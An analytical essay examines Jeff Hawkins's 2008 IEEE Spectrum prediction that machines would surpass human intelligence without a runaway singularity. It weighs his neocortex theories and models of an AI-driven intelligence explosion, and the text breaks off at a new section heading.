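# Jeff Hawkins's 2008 case for intelligent machines without a singularity

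## What Hawkins wrote, and what it was answering

In June 2008 Jeff Hawkins, an American computer designer turned brain theorist, predicted that people would build machines more intelligent than humans, perhaps quickly, and that no technological singularity would follow. The singularity, as most writers loosely use the term, is a supposed point at which machines more intelligent than humans change the world in ways no one can predict. Many who believe in it expect a feedback loop in which a machine that outdoes human engineers designs a better machine, which designs a better one still, so that intelligence increases rapidly. Hawkins rejected the idea of such a rapid increase, and he also denied that the machines would threaten humanity.

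### The author and the magazine

Hawkins made his name in handheld computers. He founded Palm Computing and then Handspring, and according to MIT Technology Review's short biography, *Jeff Hawkins*, people often credit him with starting the handheld industry. His interest in brains was older. According to CIO Insight's *Emerging Tech* (2006), he joined Intel in 1979 and tried unsuccessfully to persuade its chairman, Gordon Moore, to start a research group on neurology and artificial intelligence. From 2002 to 2005 Hawkins directed the Redwood Neuroscience Institute, which then moved to the University of California, Berkeley, as the Redwood Center for Theoretical Neuroscience. In 2005 he cofounded Numenta, which was developing a computer memory system modelled on the neocortex, the folded outer layer of the mammalian brain. Dubinsky (2007) interviewed him about his life for the Computer History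 Museum's *Oral History of Jeff Hawkins*. When Hawkins answered the magazine's question in 2008, he had a stake in the answer, because Numenta made sense only if engineers could borrow the brain's methods.

The magazine was *IEEE Spectrum*, which the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers publishes for its members. Its special report, *The Singularity* (2008), opened with pieces by the editor Glenn Zorpette and the science writer John Horgan. The title of Zorpette's introduction, *Waiting for the Rapture*, plays on a nickname for the singularity, "the rapture of the geeks". Zorpette wrote of the believers that "the emperor isn't wearing anything, for heaven's sake". The main target was the inventor Ray Kurzweil, especially Kurzweil's conclusion that some people now alive will live indefinitely, which many believers hope to do by uploading their minds into computers. Zorpette was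 much less sceptical about machine intelligence itself, calling the brain a powerful and odd computer and predicting that a conscious machine would eventually exist, though perhaps not for centuries.

Nanowerk News' *The singularity* (2008) lists the invited authors and their subjects, which varied widely. The economist Robin Hanson considered how cheap machines with no more than human intelligence would affect employment. The physicist Richard Jones argued that the tiny medical robots in many singularity stories would violate the laws of physics. In *Singular Simplicity*, the philosopher Nordmann (2008) attacked the extrapolation of growth curves, and the standfirst called the singularity story "sweeping, dramatic, simple--and wrong". The final piece was by Vernor Vinge, the computer scientist and novelist whose 1993 essay had launched the modern movement.

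Horgan argued that nobody would copy the brain by 2030 because nobody understood how it works. The brain has about 100 billion neurons, a single one of which may connect to as many as 100,000 others, and Horgan quoted the neuroscientist Eric Kandel's remark that "no one has the foggiest notion" how all this produces a conscious mind. Hawkins also doubted the singularity, but he could not use Horgan's argument because he thought the working principles of the neocortex were within reach.

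Hawkins's contribution consists of a few short paragraphs in "Tech Luminaries Address Singularity", a survey in which the magazine collected brief opinions from well-known technologists. His paragraphs offer little more than assertions with a reason attached. His full-length article for *Spectrum*, "What Intelligent Machines Need to Learn From the Neocortex", came nine years later in a special report on brains, and Numenta announced it in *Jeff's new article in IEEE Spectrum*. The magazine polled experts again for that 2017 issue, and they agreed no more than before. Crowder (2017) reported that one expected computers to match the human brain by 2029 and another in "maybe many hundred years".

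### The reply, claim by claim

Hawkins wrote that if the singularity means a time when intelligent machines design intelligent machines in such a way that they become extremely intelligent in a short period, "an exponential increase in intelligence", then "it will never happen". His phrase near the end of the reply, "runaway growth", is a convenient name for what he ruled out. It requires that machines do the designing, that the growth is exponential, and that it takes little time. A steady climb over many decades would not contradict his prediction, nor would a fast one in which human engineers did the design work. His "never" was still a much stronger claim than that of most sceptics of the period, who said only "not soon".

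His reason was that intelligence depends largely on experience and training, and "not just" on "brain size or algorithms". On this view, a machine that designs a better successor has produced only a better learner, which must still learn from experience, much as a gifted newborn must. The words "largely" and "not just" leave size and algorithms some role. The argument supports "never" only if training is also slow, and stays slow however clever the machines become, which is a further and contestable claim.

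Hawkins boldly predicted that intelligent machines would understand the world "using the same methods humans do", a phrase that reflects his theory of the neocortex. They would be creative and communicate through language. Some would be self-aware, and people would recognise these qualities in them. Two other contributors to the issue, the neuroscientists Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi, also expected conscious machines eventually, but for different reasons. They tied consciousness to the amount of information that a system generates as an integrated whole, and argued that a machine could be conscious without the language and self-awareness that Hawkins predicted. Hawkins described what machines would be able to do and did not address whether they would have subjective experience.

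Hawkins next argued that exponential growth "requires the exponential consumption of resources (matter, energy, and time)", and that such consumption always meets limits. He saw no reason for intelligent machines to be an exception. In another passage from the reply, quoted in the encyclopedia article *Technological singularity*, he applied the point to computers that improve themselves: "in the end there are limits to how big and fast computers can run". People would arrive at the same place and "just get there a bit faster". Hawkins thus allowed that self-improvement would speed progress up, but denied that it would change where progress ends. He gave no estimate of how far above human intelligence that end might lie.

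Hawkins then predicts that we "will build machines that are more 'intelligent' than humans" and that this might happen quickly, but that there will still be "no runaway growth in intelligence". He put the quotation marks around "intelligent" himself and did not explain them, but they seem to fit his doubt that one scale can rank people and machines together.

Hawkins also wrote that "there will be no single godlike intelligent machine", a line preserved in Stanford University's *The Naïveté of "Exponential" Growth* (2010). He expected intelligent machines to come "in many shapes and sizes", as computers do, and to work on many kinds of problem. The Stanford page treats this as a claim that machine intelligence will stay narrow, and groups Hawkins with critics who stress the gap between chess programs and general intelligence. That goes beyond his words, because specialised machines could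 each be more intelligent than a person, and Hawkins had just predicted machines more intelligent than people.

The remaining claim, that intelligent machines would pose no threat to humanity, is logically separate from the rest. Machines could be dangerous even without runaway growth, and runaway growth could turn out to be harmless.

### Three meanings of the singularity

Hawkins named no advocates of the singularity, and the three who matter most mean different things by the word. Whether he was disagreeing with anyone depends on whose meaning he had in mind.

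The British mathematician I. J. Good proposed the feedback loop in 1965, though without the word "singularity". He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever", in a passage that Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity* reproduces. Since designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued, such a machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. He added that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

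For Vinge, the explosion is secondary to the creation of superhuman intelligence. His 1993 essay, excerpted in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, recalls that the mathematician John von Neumann had spoken in the 1950s of an approaching "essential singularity" in human history. Von Neumann seems to have meant ordinary technical progress, but for Vinge "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity". Vinge kept to this view in the 2008 issue and described five ways superhuman intelligence might arise. In the first, the only one that requires a self-contained artificial mind, computers become superhuman. In the next two, people do, through better interfaces with computers or through changes to their own brains. In the last two, a superhuman being emerges from humanity together with the internet, or from the world's network of embedded microprocessors.

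Kurzweil defines the singularity quantitatively, as the point when computer-based intelligence significantly exceeds all human brainpower combined, according to the summary in *Technological singularity*. He does not count lesser advances, and he dated the singularity to 2045. The publisher of his latest book instead emphasises the merger of people with machines. According to its description, Kurzweil expects that by 2045 people will connect their brains directly to AI and multiply their intelligence a millionfold.

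| | What has to happen | Part played by machines designing machines | Hawkins in 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good (1965) | A machine far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity, and an intelligence explosion follows | It is the entire mechanism | Expects machines more intelligent than humans, denies the explosion |
| Vinge (1993, 2008) | Technology produces beings of more than human intelligence | None in the bare definition, though Vinge expects it | Expects such machines |
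| Kurzweil (2005) | Machine intelligence far exceeds all human brains combined | It speeds up an exponential trend already under way | Denies that exponential growth can last |

Hawkins predicted a singularity by Vinge's minimal definition, because he expected machines to become smarter than people. Vinge ended the 2008 article by imagining that research into the mind might leave us with "nothing but devices that are smarter than we are", and added that this *is* the singularity. Hawkins's prediction might not meet a stricter wording of Vinge's, quoted by Centauri Dreams, about creatures who surpass humans "in every intellectual and creative dimension", since a population of machines with different specialities might never contain one that did. They disagreed mainly about what would happen next. Asked whether computers will ever be as smart as humans, Vinge suggested the answer "Yes, but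 only briefly", because they would soon be far beyond us. Hawkins thought that they would pass us and then keep improving at the pace of other technologies.

Hawkins's opening definition is close to Good's, with a deadline added, and closer still to Zorpette's. In Zorpette's introduction, superintelligent machines create smarter ones, and each new generation arrives in "weeks or days" instead of years. Hawkins's reply makes most sense as an answer to this version, which the magazine had presented to its readers.

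### The quarrel over the word

Hawkins disliked the term "singularity". He wrote that a singularity is a state in which physical laws no longer apply because some value goes to infinity, such as the curvature of space-time at the centre of a black hole. Nobody can predict what happens there. Machine intelligence will never be infinite, he argued, so the term describes something that cannot occur.

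The complaint about infinity fails as a criticism of Kurzweil, who had answered it two years before, when the writer Kevin Kelly raised a version of it. In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'* (2006), Kurzweil explained that the metaphor refers to the event horizon, the boundary around a black hole past which an outside observer cannot easily see. Densities at the horizon are finite. The future beyond the singularity is likewise hard to see into because the change is so profound, and "discussions of infinity are not relevant". In the book Kelly was criticising, *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil had already put a ceiling of about 10^90 calculations per second on the intelligence that the universe can support, though he speculated that a civilisation able to colonise other universes might exceed any finite level. He also observed there that physicists use the word "singularity"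 for something that quantum mechanics does not allow to be infinite.

Hawkins's objection also doesn't fit his own definition. He defined the singularity as an exponential increase and then objected that a singularity is infinite. Let *I* stand for the intelligence of the best machines. If *I* grows in proportion to itself, d*I*/d*t* = *kI*, the result is exponential growth, *I* = *I*₀e^(*kt*), which becomes enormous but is finite at every date. If *I* grows in proportion to its own square, d*I*/d*t* = *kI*², the solution is *I* = *I*₀/(1 − *kI*₀*t*), which goes to infinity at the time *t* = 1/(*kI*₀). Only this second kind of growth, called hyperbolic, contains a singularity in the mathematical sense. Hawkins's objection therefore applies only to hyperbolic growth, which he had not mentioned.

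An old remark in *comments on Vinge's Singularity* also applies to the hyperbolic case. One contributor pointed out that "every singularity can be made non-singular by a simple resistive term", by which he meant that things break, power fails and nothing works perfectly. Subtracting a drag of *cI*³ from the second equation, for example, makes intelligence level off at *k*/*c* instead of going to infinity. This is a tidier form of Hawkins's point about limits. But it shows only that the growth stops somewhere, and if *k*/*c* is a million times the human level, the limit will be little comfort to people living through the growth.

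Vinge's version doesn't need an infinite quantity either. He thought we couldn't imagine events after the singularity, just as a flatworm can't imagine opera, because the minds involved would be too far above ours. Someone who expects machines more intelligent than humans has to address that claim on its merits, whatever it is called. Hawkins's "never" rests on arguments about training and resources, so the dispute over the word "singularity" makes it neither stronger nor weaker.

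### Hawkins among the other contributors

Hawkins's position was odd among the survey replies because he rejected the singularity as flatly as anyone while forecasting creative, self-aware machines more intelligent than people. Steven Pinker, the Harvard psychologist, saw "not the slightest reason to believe in a coming singularity" and likened it to the domed cities and jet packs of his childhood. He also wrote that sheer processing power is not pixie dust, a point close to Hawkins's about brain size. Gordon Moore, the Intel cofounder who had once turned down Hawkins's proposal for a brain research group, called himself a sceptic and admitted that he did not know why. He did suggest that machines might surpass people intellectually and still fall short of what evolution has given the human body, such as fingers. Douglas Hofstadter, who studies mental processes by modelling them on computers,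 doubted that the singularity would happen "in the next couple of centuries", though he has since come much closer to expecting dramatic change soon. John Casti, who builds simulations of complex human systems, found the idea scientifically and philosophically sound and wondered only about the timing. Gordon Bell of Microsoft basically supported it but had trouble seeing the specific steps by which exponential growth would take over.

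Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT whose views were closest to Hawkins's, wrote one of the articles. He expected machines to become more intelligent generation by generation, under ordinary economic pressure, with no sudden "big bang" that brings an artificial mind to life. In his words, "the singularity will be a period, not an event". Brooks was more cautious than Hawkins about the remaining work. He thought a true general intelligence would need the object recognition of a two-year-old, the language of a four-year-old, the dexterity of a six-year-old and the social understanding of an eight-year-old. Building one might take ten years or a hundred, and he strongly suspected that machines with humanlike cognition would not arrive before 2030.

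Brooks also agreed that machines would not take over, but he expected people to build the new technology into their own heads and bodies as it appeared. There would then be no separate "us" to take over from, and people would always stay a step ahead of any standalone machine. In Hawkins's forecast, machines remain separate from people and surpass them, so his assurance about safety has to depend on what the machines themselves are like.

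## The brain theory behind the forecast

Hawkins was confident that intelligent machines would come because he thought he already knew, in outline, how the neocortex works. He had already published his theory, which he called the memory-prediction framework, in *On Intelligence* (2004), written with the science journalist Sandra Blakeslee. According to Hawkins, the neocortex stores sequences of patterns and uses them to predict what comes next, and intelligence consists in doing this well. He considered behaviour secondary, because a person who lies still in a dark room and thinks is intelligent without doing anything an observer could test. He therefore regarded Alan Turing's conversational test for machine intelligence as misguided.

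He also believed that the whole neocortex runs on one learning procedure. The tissue looks much the same whether it handles vision, hearing, language or movement, and the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle had proposed that it does the same job everywhere. *Hierarchical Temporal Memory* (Hawkins and George, 2006), a white paper for Numenta, treated this as long established. If that was right, engineers had only one algorithm to find, and it would apply to every human skill. But similar tissue is only indirect evidence for a single algorithm, and much of Hawkins's optimism depended on inferring one from the other.

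### How the theory works

Hawkins and George described a tree-like hierarchy of small memory units called nodes. Nodes at the bottom receive raw data from a small part of the sensory input, such as a patch of an image. Each node stores the most common patterns in its input, then the order in which they usually occur. When the input fits a stored sequence, the node passes a name for the sequence up to its parent and sends predictions down to its children.

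Suppose a low node in a hierarchy for hearing has stored the openings of "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star" (C C G G A A G) and "Happy Birthday" (C C D C F E). After two Cs the tunes are equally likely, and the node predicts G or D. When a G arrives, the probability shifts to "Twinkle", and the node sends up a label for that phrase in place of the separate notes. The node above receives a slower stream, one label per phrase, and has stored the usual order of the phrases. It therefore predicts the next phrase and sends the prediction down to the lower node, which expands it into F F E E D D C. If one of those notes is muffled, the system will still identify it from the prediction.

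A listener notices a wrong note at once because it breaks the prediction. Similarly, Hawkins wrote, if someone moves the knob on your front door an inch while you are out, you will notice when you reach for it, even though you had not been thinking about the knob. He concluded that the brain makes such predictions constantly and that we become aware of them mainly when they fail. Hawkins and George suggested that in the software version, a strong unexpected pattern could open a pathway up the hierarchy and so draw attention to itself.

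The hierarchy also resolves conflicts between the senses. In one example, a node that receives a picture assigns 80% to a dog and 20% to a cat, while a node that receives a sound assigns 80% to a pig and 20% to a cat. The simplest way for their parent node to combine these is to multiply the two figures for each animal. Dog gets 0.8 × 0 = 0, pig gets 0 × 0.8 = 0, and cat gets 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so the parent node settles on cat, which neither child node favoured.

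The system saves memory by sharing parts among objects. A patch of 10 by 10 black or white pixels has 2^100, or about 10^30, possible patterns, so a bottom node stores perhaps 50 or 100 common ones and measures how closely each new input matches them. Dogs, cats and cars all have edges and corners, and higher nodes store only combinations of these parts. Hawkins and George admitted that the system cannot easily learn an object whose parts are new to it.

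### What the software could do in 2007 and 2008

Numenta called its software version of the theory hierarchical temporal memory, or HTM, and released a research edition in March 2007. The next month Hawkins (2007) presented it to *Spectrum*'s readers in *Why Can't a Computer be more Like a Brain?* In the article's opening, reposted as *Learn Like A Human* (2007), he wrote that users configure an HTM and then train it on sensory data, and that HTMs "learn in much the same way that children do".

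The training data had to change over time, even for a system that would later recognise still pictures. Hawkins and George gave the example of a watermelon. Its green outside and red inside look almost nothing alike, so a system that groups pictures by resemblance will never put them together. Someone who turns a cut melon in their hands sees one view flow into the other, and so learns that both belong to one object. Where experience provides no such link, as between apples and oranges, a trainer could supply the label "fruit".

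The demonstrations were modest. In one, an HTM learned to tell solid from textured "bitworms", strings of 16 ones and zeros, and classified 411 of 420 correctly. In another, it learned simple line drawings of things such as dogs and mugs, and recognised distorted and noisy versions. Numenta had also left an important part of the theory out of this release, in which information travelled only up the hierarchy and the higher nodes sent no predictions down.

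Bobier (2007) soon tested the software independently in *Handwritten Digit Recognition using Hierarchical Temporal Memory*, training it on 7,291 images of handwritten digits from the US Postal Service and testing it on 2,007 others. The network had 64 nodes in its bottom layer, each covering 4 by 4 pixels, four in the next layer and one at the top. It recognised 89.24% of the test digits with the default settings and 96.26% with adjusted ones. Bobier chose the adjusted settings by their score on the test images, which inflates the result. Even so, it was no better than the leading methods, the best of which had reached 98.9% on greyscale versions of the same digits. Training took 7 to 14 hours on a laptop, considerably longer than rival methods.

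Hawkins and George acknowledged other gaps. Their HTMs could not remember particular events, only the regularities behind them. They expected to spend many years improving the sequence-learning algorithms. They suspected that an HTM could take words directly as input, but did not yet know. Hawkins was still confident. In November 2007, seven months before the reply, his evidence was a theory of the brain and some programs that could sort small pictures. That month he gave Purdue University's *Philip F. Bagwell Lecture* (2007) on how the theory "May Lead to Truly Intelligent Machines".

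### Where the claim about experience comes from

Hawkins's 2008 statement that intelligence depends largely on experience and training closely follows the white paper. Hawkins and George wrote there that an HTM's capability is "determined largely by what it has been exposed to". The same software learns to forecast weather if it receives temperatures and pressures, and to monitor computer networks if it receives traffic data. Its size and algorithm limit how much it can learn, but everything it learns about the world comes from its input.

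The theory also implies that high nodes can't form useful categories until the nodes below them have settled, because until then the names passed up to them keep changing meaning. Hawkins and George compared this with learning new words, which is easy in a language you speak and much harder in one whose sounds you have never heard. An untrained HTM would therefore have to build its knowledge from the bottom up, however well engineers designed it.

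But any system that learns from data, not just the neocortex, gets most of its abilities from the data. This includes the artificial neural networks that Hawkins dismissed in the same *Spectrum* article for their "highly simplistic view of how the brain operates". The claim about experience could therefore be true even if his theory of the brain were false.

### Would brain algorithms work in software?

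Hawkins thought that engineers needed only the brain's basic principles, not a cell-by-cell copy, and could then write programs that follow them. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who was building a system called Novamente, agreed with this in general but doubted the conclusions Hawkins drew from it. In *On Biological and Digital Intelligence*, Goertzel (2004) argued that the brain's algorithms are highly specialised for "neural wetware", and that software would need totally different algorithms to serve the same broad purposes efficiently on computer hardware.

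Goertzel's example was Hebbian learning, in which connections strengthen between neurons that are active together. He suspected that in the brain this process is a rough form of reasoning with probabilities. If so, a programmer would do better to write the probabilistic reasoning directly, since imitating the neurons would waste computing power. He also thought that Hawkins, in *On Intelligence*, had skipped the hard question of how a brain selects the useful predictions from the vast number it could make at any moment. Goertzel called the disagreement about algorithms a matter of intuition and conceded that "neither of us really knows".

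Later events favoured Goertzel on the main point. The most capable AI systems learn by backpropagation, which works backwards from a network's errors to adjust all its connections. *Thousand-Brains Systems* (Leadholm, Clay and colleagues, 2025), which Hawkins co-wrote, argues that attempts to find backpropagation in the brain conflict with several facts of neurobiology. If this is right, the method that succeeded on digital computers is not the one the brain uses. Goertzel, however, had bet on probabilistic logic and on programs that evolve by selection, not on backpropagation.

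### From HTM to the Thousand Brains Project

In December 2014 Hawkins forecast success in under five years. Numenta had not built an intelligent machine when that period ended in December 2019. The company's software had meanwhile gained a narrower use, and Numenta's *About the NuPIC category* recommends it particularly for predicting data streams and detecting anomalies in them.

The theory had changed too. Hawkins's 2017 article for *Spectrum* named three features of biological intelligence that machines would need. Numenta noted that it was the first piece in which he wrote about the company's work on combining sensation with movement. That work became the Thousand Brains theory, which he presented to general readers in *A Thousand Brains* (2021). In the newer theory, every cortical column learns models of whole objects by itself, whereas in an HTM only the upper levels represent whole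 objects. A cortical column is a small cluster of neurons that runs through the thickness of the neocortex, and it learns through movement. As a fingertip moves over a cup, the column records what the finger feels and where on the cup, using a coordinate system that Hawkins calls a reference frame. Thousands of columns hold their own models of the cup and reach agreement by a kind of vote. Hawkins thinks the brain also arranges abstract subjects, such as mathematics, in reference frames.

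*The Thousand Brains Project* (Clay, Leadholm and Hawkins, 2024) sets out a research programme to build such systems, and the project has since left Numenta to become a non-profit organisation. Its software, Monty, is named after Mountcastle. Leadholm and colleagues published the first quantitative tests of Monty in 2025, using 77 simulated household objects. Monty senses only a small patch of an object at a time and has to move its sensor to learn more. A red curved patch could belong to a mug or a bowl, but the arrangement of several patches fits only the mug. When two candidates remain, say a mug and a soup can, Monty lines up its stored models of both and calculates which point on the mug is farthest from any point on the can. That point is on the handle, so the sensor moves there next.

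For comparison, the team used vision transformers, a standard deep-learning design for images. Most of these had already trained on 14 million pictures. Monty and the transformers then learned each object from the same 14 angles and were tested on five new ones. Leadholm and colleagues report that Monty's learning compared favourably in speed, in the amount of computing needed and in the ability to add objects without losing old ones. The setting was easy, because each object appeared alone and, when Monty selected the handle to check, the simulator placed the sensor there. The team describes Monty as being at "a nascent stage of development".

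Progress since then has been gradual, and eighteen years after the *Spectrum* reply, the programme's published achievements still concern recognising objects. The Thousand Brains Project's *The Legend of Monty* (2025) lists work on objects made of other objects, a robot hackathon and an ultrasound project. In the project's *Meet Monty 2026* (2025), the team took questions about how it would extend Monty to abstract thought and planning, and whether the system would scale. Other researchers have also taken up the ideas. *NeuroHex* (2026) uses reference frames in a system meant to learn continuously, and *Temporal Coding as a Substrate for Sensorimotor Object Inference* (2026) reworks the design with spiking neurons, which communicate in brief pulses as real neurons do.

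### Did the forecast come true?

By late 2026 machines hold fluent conversations and write most of the code at the leading AI laboratories. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with the company's model Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). The proof was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). All these machines came from deep learning, which trains artificial neural networks with many layers at enormous scale, and none came from Numenta's approach.

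Hawkins was arguably right, but others achieved his goal first. In the 2007 article he wrote that a five-year-old could understand speech, tell a cat from a dog and play catch, while computers could not. He complained that the program that beat the world chess champion couldn't talk about chess. Machines can now do all of this except play catch. How they do it partly fits his theory, since a language model's basic training consists of predicting the next piece of text. Hawkins and George had called the prediction of novel events "the essence of creativity and planning".

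Hawkins argues that today's AI systems are not intelligent, in a chapter of *A Thousand Brains* titled "Why There Is No 'I' in AI", and the 2025 paper gives the reasons at length. Deep-learning systems take in far more language than any child hears, but they do so passively, without moving through the world. When they train on something new, they tend to overwrite what they learned before. Image systems rely on texture where people rely on shape. Leadholm and colleagues say such systems lack "core attributes of biological intelligence", though Clay and colleagues call their own approach complementary to deep learning.

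These differences are real, and needing huge amounts of data is a serious weakness in a robot that has to learn on the job. But they are a poor reason to deny that a machine that helps to prove the Riemann hypothesis is intelligent. Hawkins didn't mention movement or reference frames in his 2008 reply. He promised creativity and language, and said that people would recognise these qualities in the machines. If he now insists on the stricter standard, he has to count his forecast as unfulfilled, and Monty is a long way from fulfilling it.

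In 2008, Hawkins was largely right about what machines would be able to do, but wrong that they would do it by "the same methods humans do". He also predicted that some of them would be self-aware, for which there is no agreed test. His success is weak evidence for his brain theory, because engineers built the machines using a method he had rejected. This is also a problem for the rest of his reply, where he reasoned about the limits and motives of machines modeled on the neocortex, which are not the kind engineers have built.

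## Would training time and limited resources prevent runaway growth?

Hawkins gave two reasons for his "never", one about experience and one about resources, and he spent only a sentence or two on each. A reader has to fill in the steps. The argument from experience seems to run as follows:

1. A system's intelligence depends largely on its experience and training.
2. Experience and training take time.
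3. A machine that designs a better machine therefore does not have a more intelligent one at once.
4. So machines that design machines cannot bring about an exponential rise in intelligence within a short period.

Hawkins stated the first and last lines of this argument. The fourth line doesn't follow from the third, because a process can take time at every step and still be fast. Suppose each generation of machines is twice as intelligent as the last, on whatever scale, and needs six months of training no matter how clever its designers are. After ten years, intelligence would have doubled twenty times, growing exponentially by a factor of about a million even with training time included. If training took twenty years, as a human upbringing does, there would be only five doublings in a century, a factor of 32, and Hawkins would be right.

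A fixed training time rules out only hyperbolic growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the last. For Hawkins to conclude that a singularity will never happen, he also needs machines to learn about as slowly as people, each generation to need longer training than the last, or the gains to shrink.

### How fast machines gain experience

Hawkins's own book gives reasons to doubt that machines must learn slowly. Montana State University's course notes on the chapter of *On Intelligence* about the future list four features that could make intelligent machines disruptive in the long term: speed, capacity, replicability and sensory systems. Speed and replicability bear directly on training. A neuron takes about a millisecond to fire, while a transistor switches in well under a millionth of that time, so a machine can get through data much faster than a brain can. Every child also has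 to start learning from nothing, whereas a trained network is a file that an engineer can copy in minutes, so the developer has to train it only once.

Hawkins's argument about training time works well for subjects in which experience can't be hurried. A machine that had to learn biology from new experiments would have to wait for cells to grow, and months for patients in a drug trial to recover or fail to, however quickly it thought. A robot that practises with real tools can practise only as fast as the tools move. But the runaway growth Hawkins denied would come from machines designing machines, and most experiments in that field are computer programs. How long they take depends mainly on how many chips the researchers have, so in that field the argument about time becomes one about resources.

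Hawkins's argument suggests that every new model would still have to be trained from scratch. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines whether this would prevent a "software intelligence explosion", a period in which AI has taken over all AI research and software progress feeds on itself. The paper's median guess is that, without retraining, software efficiency would have to double about five times before the pace of progress doubled. Retraining adds a sixth doubling, which developers would use to train an equally capable model with half the computation, and so in half the time. This keeps training from falling behind the rest of the research, but acceleration takes about 20% longer.

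A harsher calculation assumes that machines take over the research suddenly, while a training run still lasts 100 days. In one version, progress that would have gone to infinity in five months without retraining takes sixteen. If training runs have already shortened to 30 days, it takes ten. (Infinity here is a product of the equations. In reality some limit would come first.)

Forethought calls this a rough research note. It assumes that AI can do all the research, that the returns are good enough for progress to accelerate, and that using more chips in parallel can shorten a training run. If more chips can't shorten it, the delay could be much greater. Hawkins was right that training would slow the process down, by a factor of three in the harsher calculation, but an explosion that takes sixteen months still happens "in a short period of time".

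### Does exponential growth need exponential resources?

The second argument is more general:

1. Exponential growth requires exponential consumption of matter, energy and time.
2. There are always limits to such consumption.
3. So exponential growth in intelligence always comes to an end.
4. So there will be no runaway growth in intelligence.

Time does not belong among the resources that exponential growth consumes exponentially. A quantity that doubles every year grows about a thousandfold in ten years and a millionfold in twenty, so its growth uses time at a steady rate.

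Growth in intelligence requires matching growth in matter and energy only if efficiency stays fixed. Intelligence can be written as *I* = *A* × *R*, where *R* is the computing hardware in use and *A* is the intelligence the software gets from each unit of it. Doubling *A* doubles *I* without extra chips or electricity. Hardware can also become more efficient. Vinge, writing in the issue that Zorpette and Horgan introduced, was encouraged by the exponential improvement in computer hardware, much of which came from smaller transistors that let the same piece of silicon do more. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, and Hawkins thinks engineers can borrow its methods, so he should expect that *A* can rise a long way.

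In December 2014, Hawkins himself said that progress towards intelligent machines "is incremental but also exponential", according to *Reverse engineering the neural cortex* (2014).

Efficiency has limits too, so the second premise still holds in a revised form. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* considers what it would take to fit thirty years of AI progress into one year after AI has automated AI research. Either software would have to become about 10^30 times more efficient, or researchers would have to find a new paradigm that brought huge progress without such a gain. This quantifies Hawkins's point and makes the most extreme scenarios look doubtful, but a wide range of less extreme ones remains possible.

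### Growth with a ceiling

The last step of the resource argument, from "growth ends" to "no runaway growth", is the one that fails. The equations for exponential and hyperbolic growth are two cases of a more general one, in which *I* has the value 1 when machines take over the design work:

d*I*/d*t* = *kI*^*p*.

The exponent *p* measures how much a more intelligent designer speeds up the next improvement. The table uses *k* = 0.69 per year, which gives a doubling time of one year when *p* = 1.

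| *p* | Solution | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ½ | *I* = (1 + *kt*/2)² | About 20 after ten years, and slowing relative to its size |
| 1 | *I* = e^(*kt*) | About 1,000 after ten years |
| 2 | *I* = 1/(1 − *kt*) | Infinite after about 1.4 years |

Much of the dispute over an intelligence explosion is about *p*. If good ideas become harder to find faster than the machines become better at finding them, *p* is below 1 and Hawkins's conclusion holds even without energy limits. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argue from empirical evidence that the feedback could overcome these diminishing returns once AI automates AI research, a stage no laboratory has reached. That would put *p* above 1 in this model.

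Adding Hawkins's limit to the exponential case, with a ceiling of 1,000, gives d*I*/d*t* = *kI*(1 − *I*/1000), the logistic equation that biologists use for populations. Intelligence reaches about 31 after five years and 500 after about ten, and then levels off. The ceiling makes almost no difference for most of the decade, just as one bacterium in a flask can multiply into billions overnight before the sugar runs out. Raising the ceiling to 10,000 would delay the halfway point by only about three years.

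A limit rules out infinite growth but still allows a large, fast rise, unless it is close to the starting level. A ceiling of 3 times the starting level would support Hawkins's conclusion, but a ceiling of 1,000 times would not. We can't tell which is more likely just from knowing that "there are always limits."

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers sorted the possible obstacles to an intelligence explosion. Some are structural. Intelligence might have an upper limit not far above ours, or each gain might lead to a smaller one. Others, such as deliberate prevention, a disaster or a shortage of resources, would stop an explosion that was otherwise possible. Chalmers granted that most feedback loops in nature run out of energy or something else they need, but he didn't think it obvious that this one would do so before machines were well beyond people. He also saw little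 reason to suppose that humans are near the upper limit. He defended only the conditional claim that an explosion will follow if nothing defeats it, but that is enough against Hawkins, because Hawkins's argument requires the shortage to be certain and to come early.

### Are chips the bottleneck?

An early shortage is plausible because the relevant limit may be the number of chips a laboratory has this year, which is well below any physical limit. AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas. If AI supplied ten times as much research labour and the number of chips stayed the same, research would speed up by less than ten times. How much less depends on how well extra thought can replace experiments. A common economic formula, Cobb-Douglas, raises each input to a power and multiplies the results. If both powers are one half, output is the square root of the product of labour and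 computing power, so ten times the labour gives 3.2 times the output. If each idea instead needs a fixed number of experiments and the chips are already busy, the extra labour adds no output.

It is also unclear how much AI speeds up the researchers' own work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers each produced eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before, but said this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a note for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, Thomas Kwa used the Cobb-Douglas formula to estimate a gain of √8, or about 2.8 times, if researchers used to spend half their time coding. His estimate assumes that the new code is as good as the old, and others at METR disagreed with it. A commenter worried that teams may just be trying out more ideas with less effort and finding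 good ones about as often as before.

### The pace at Anthropic

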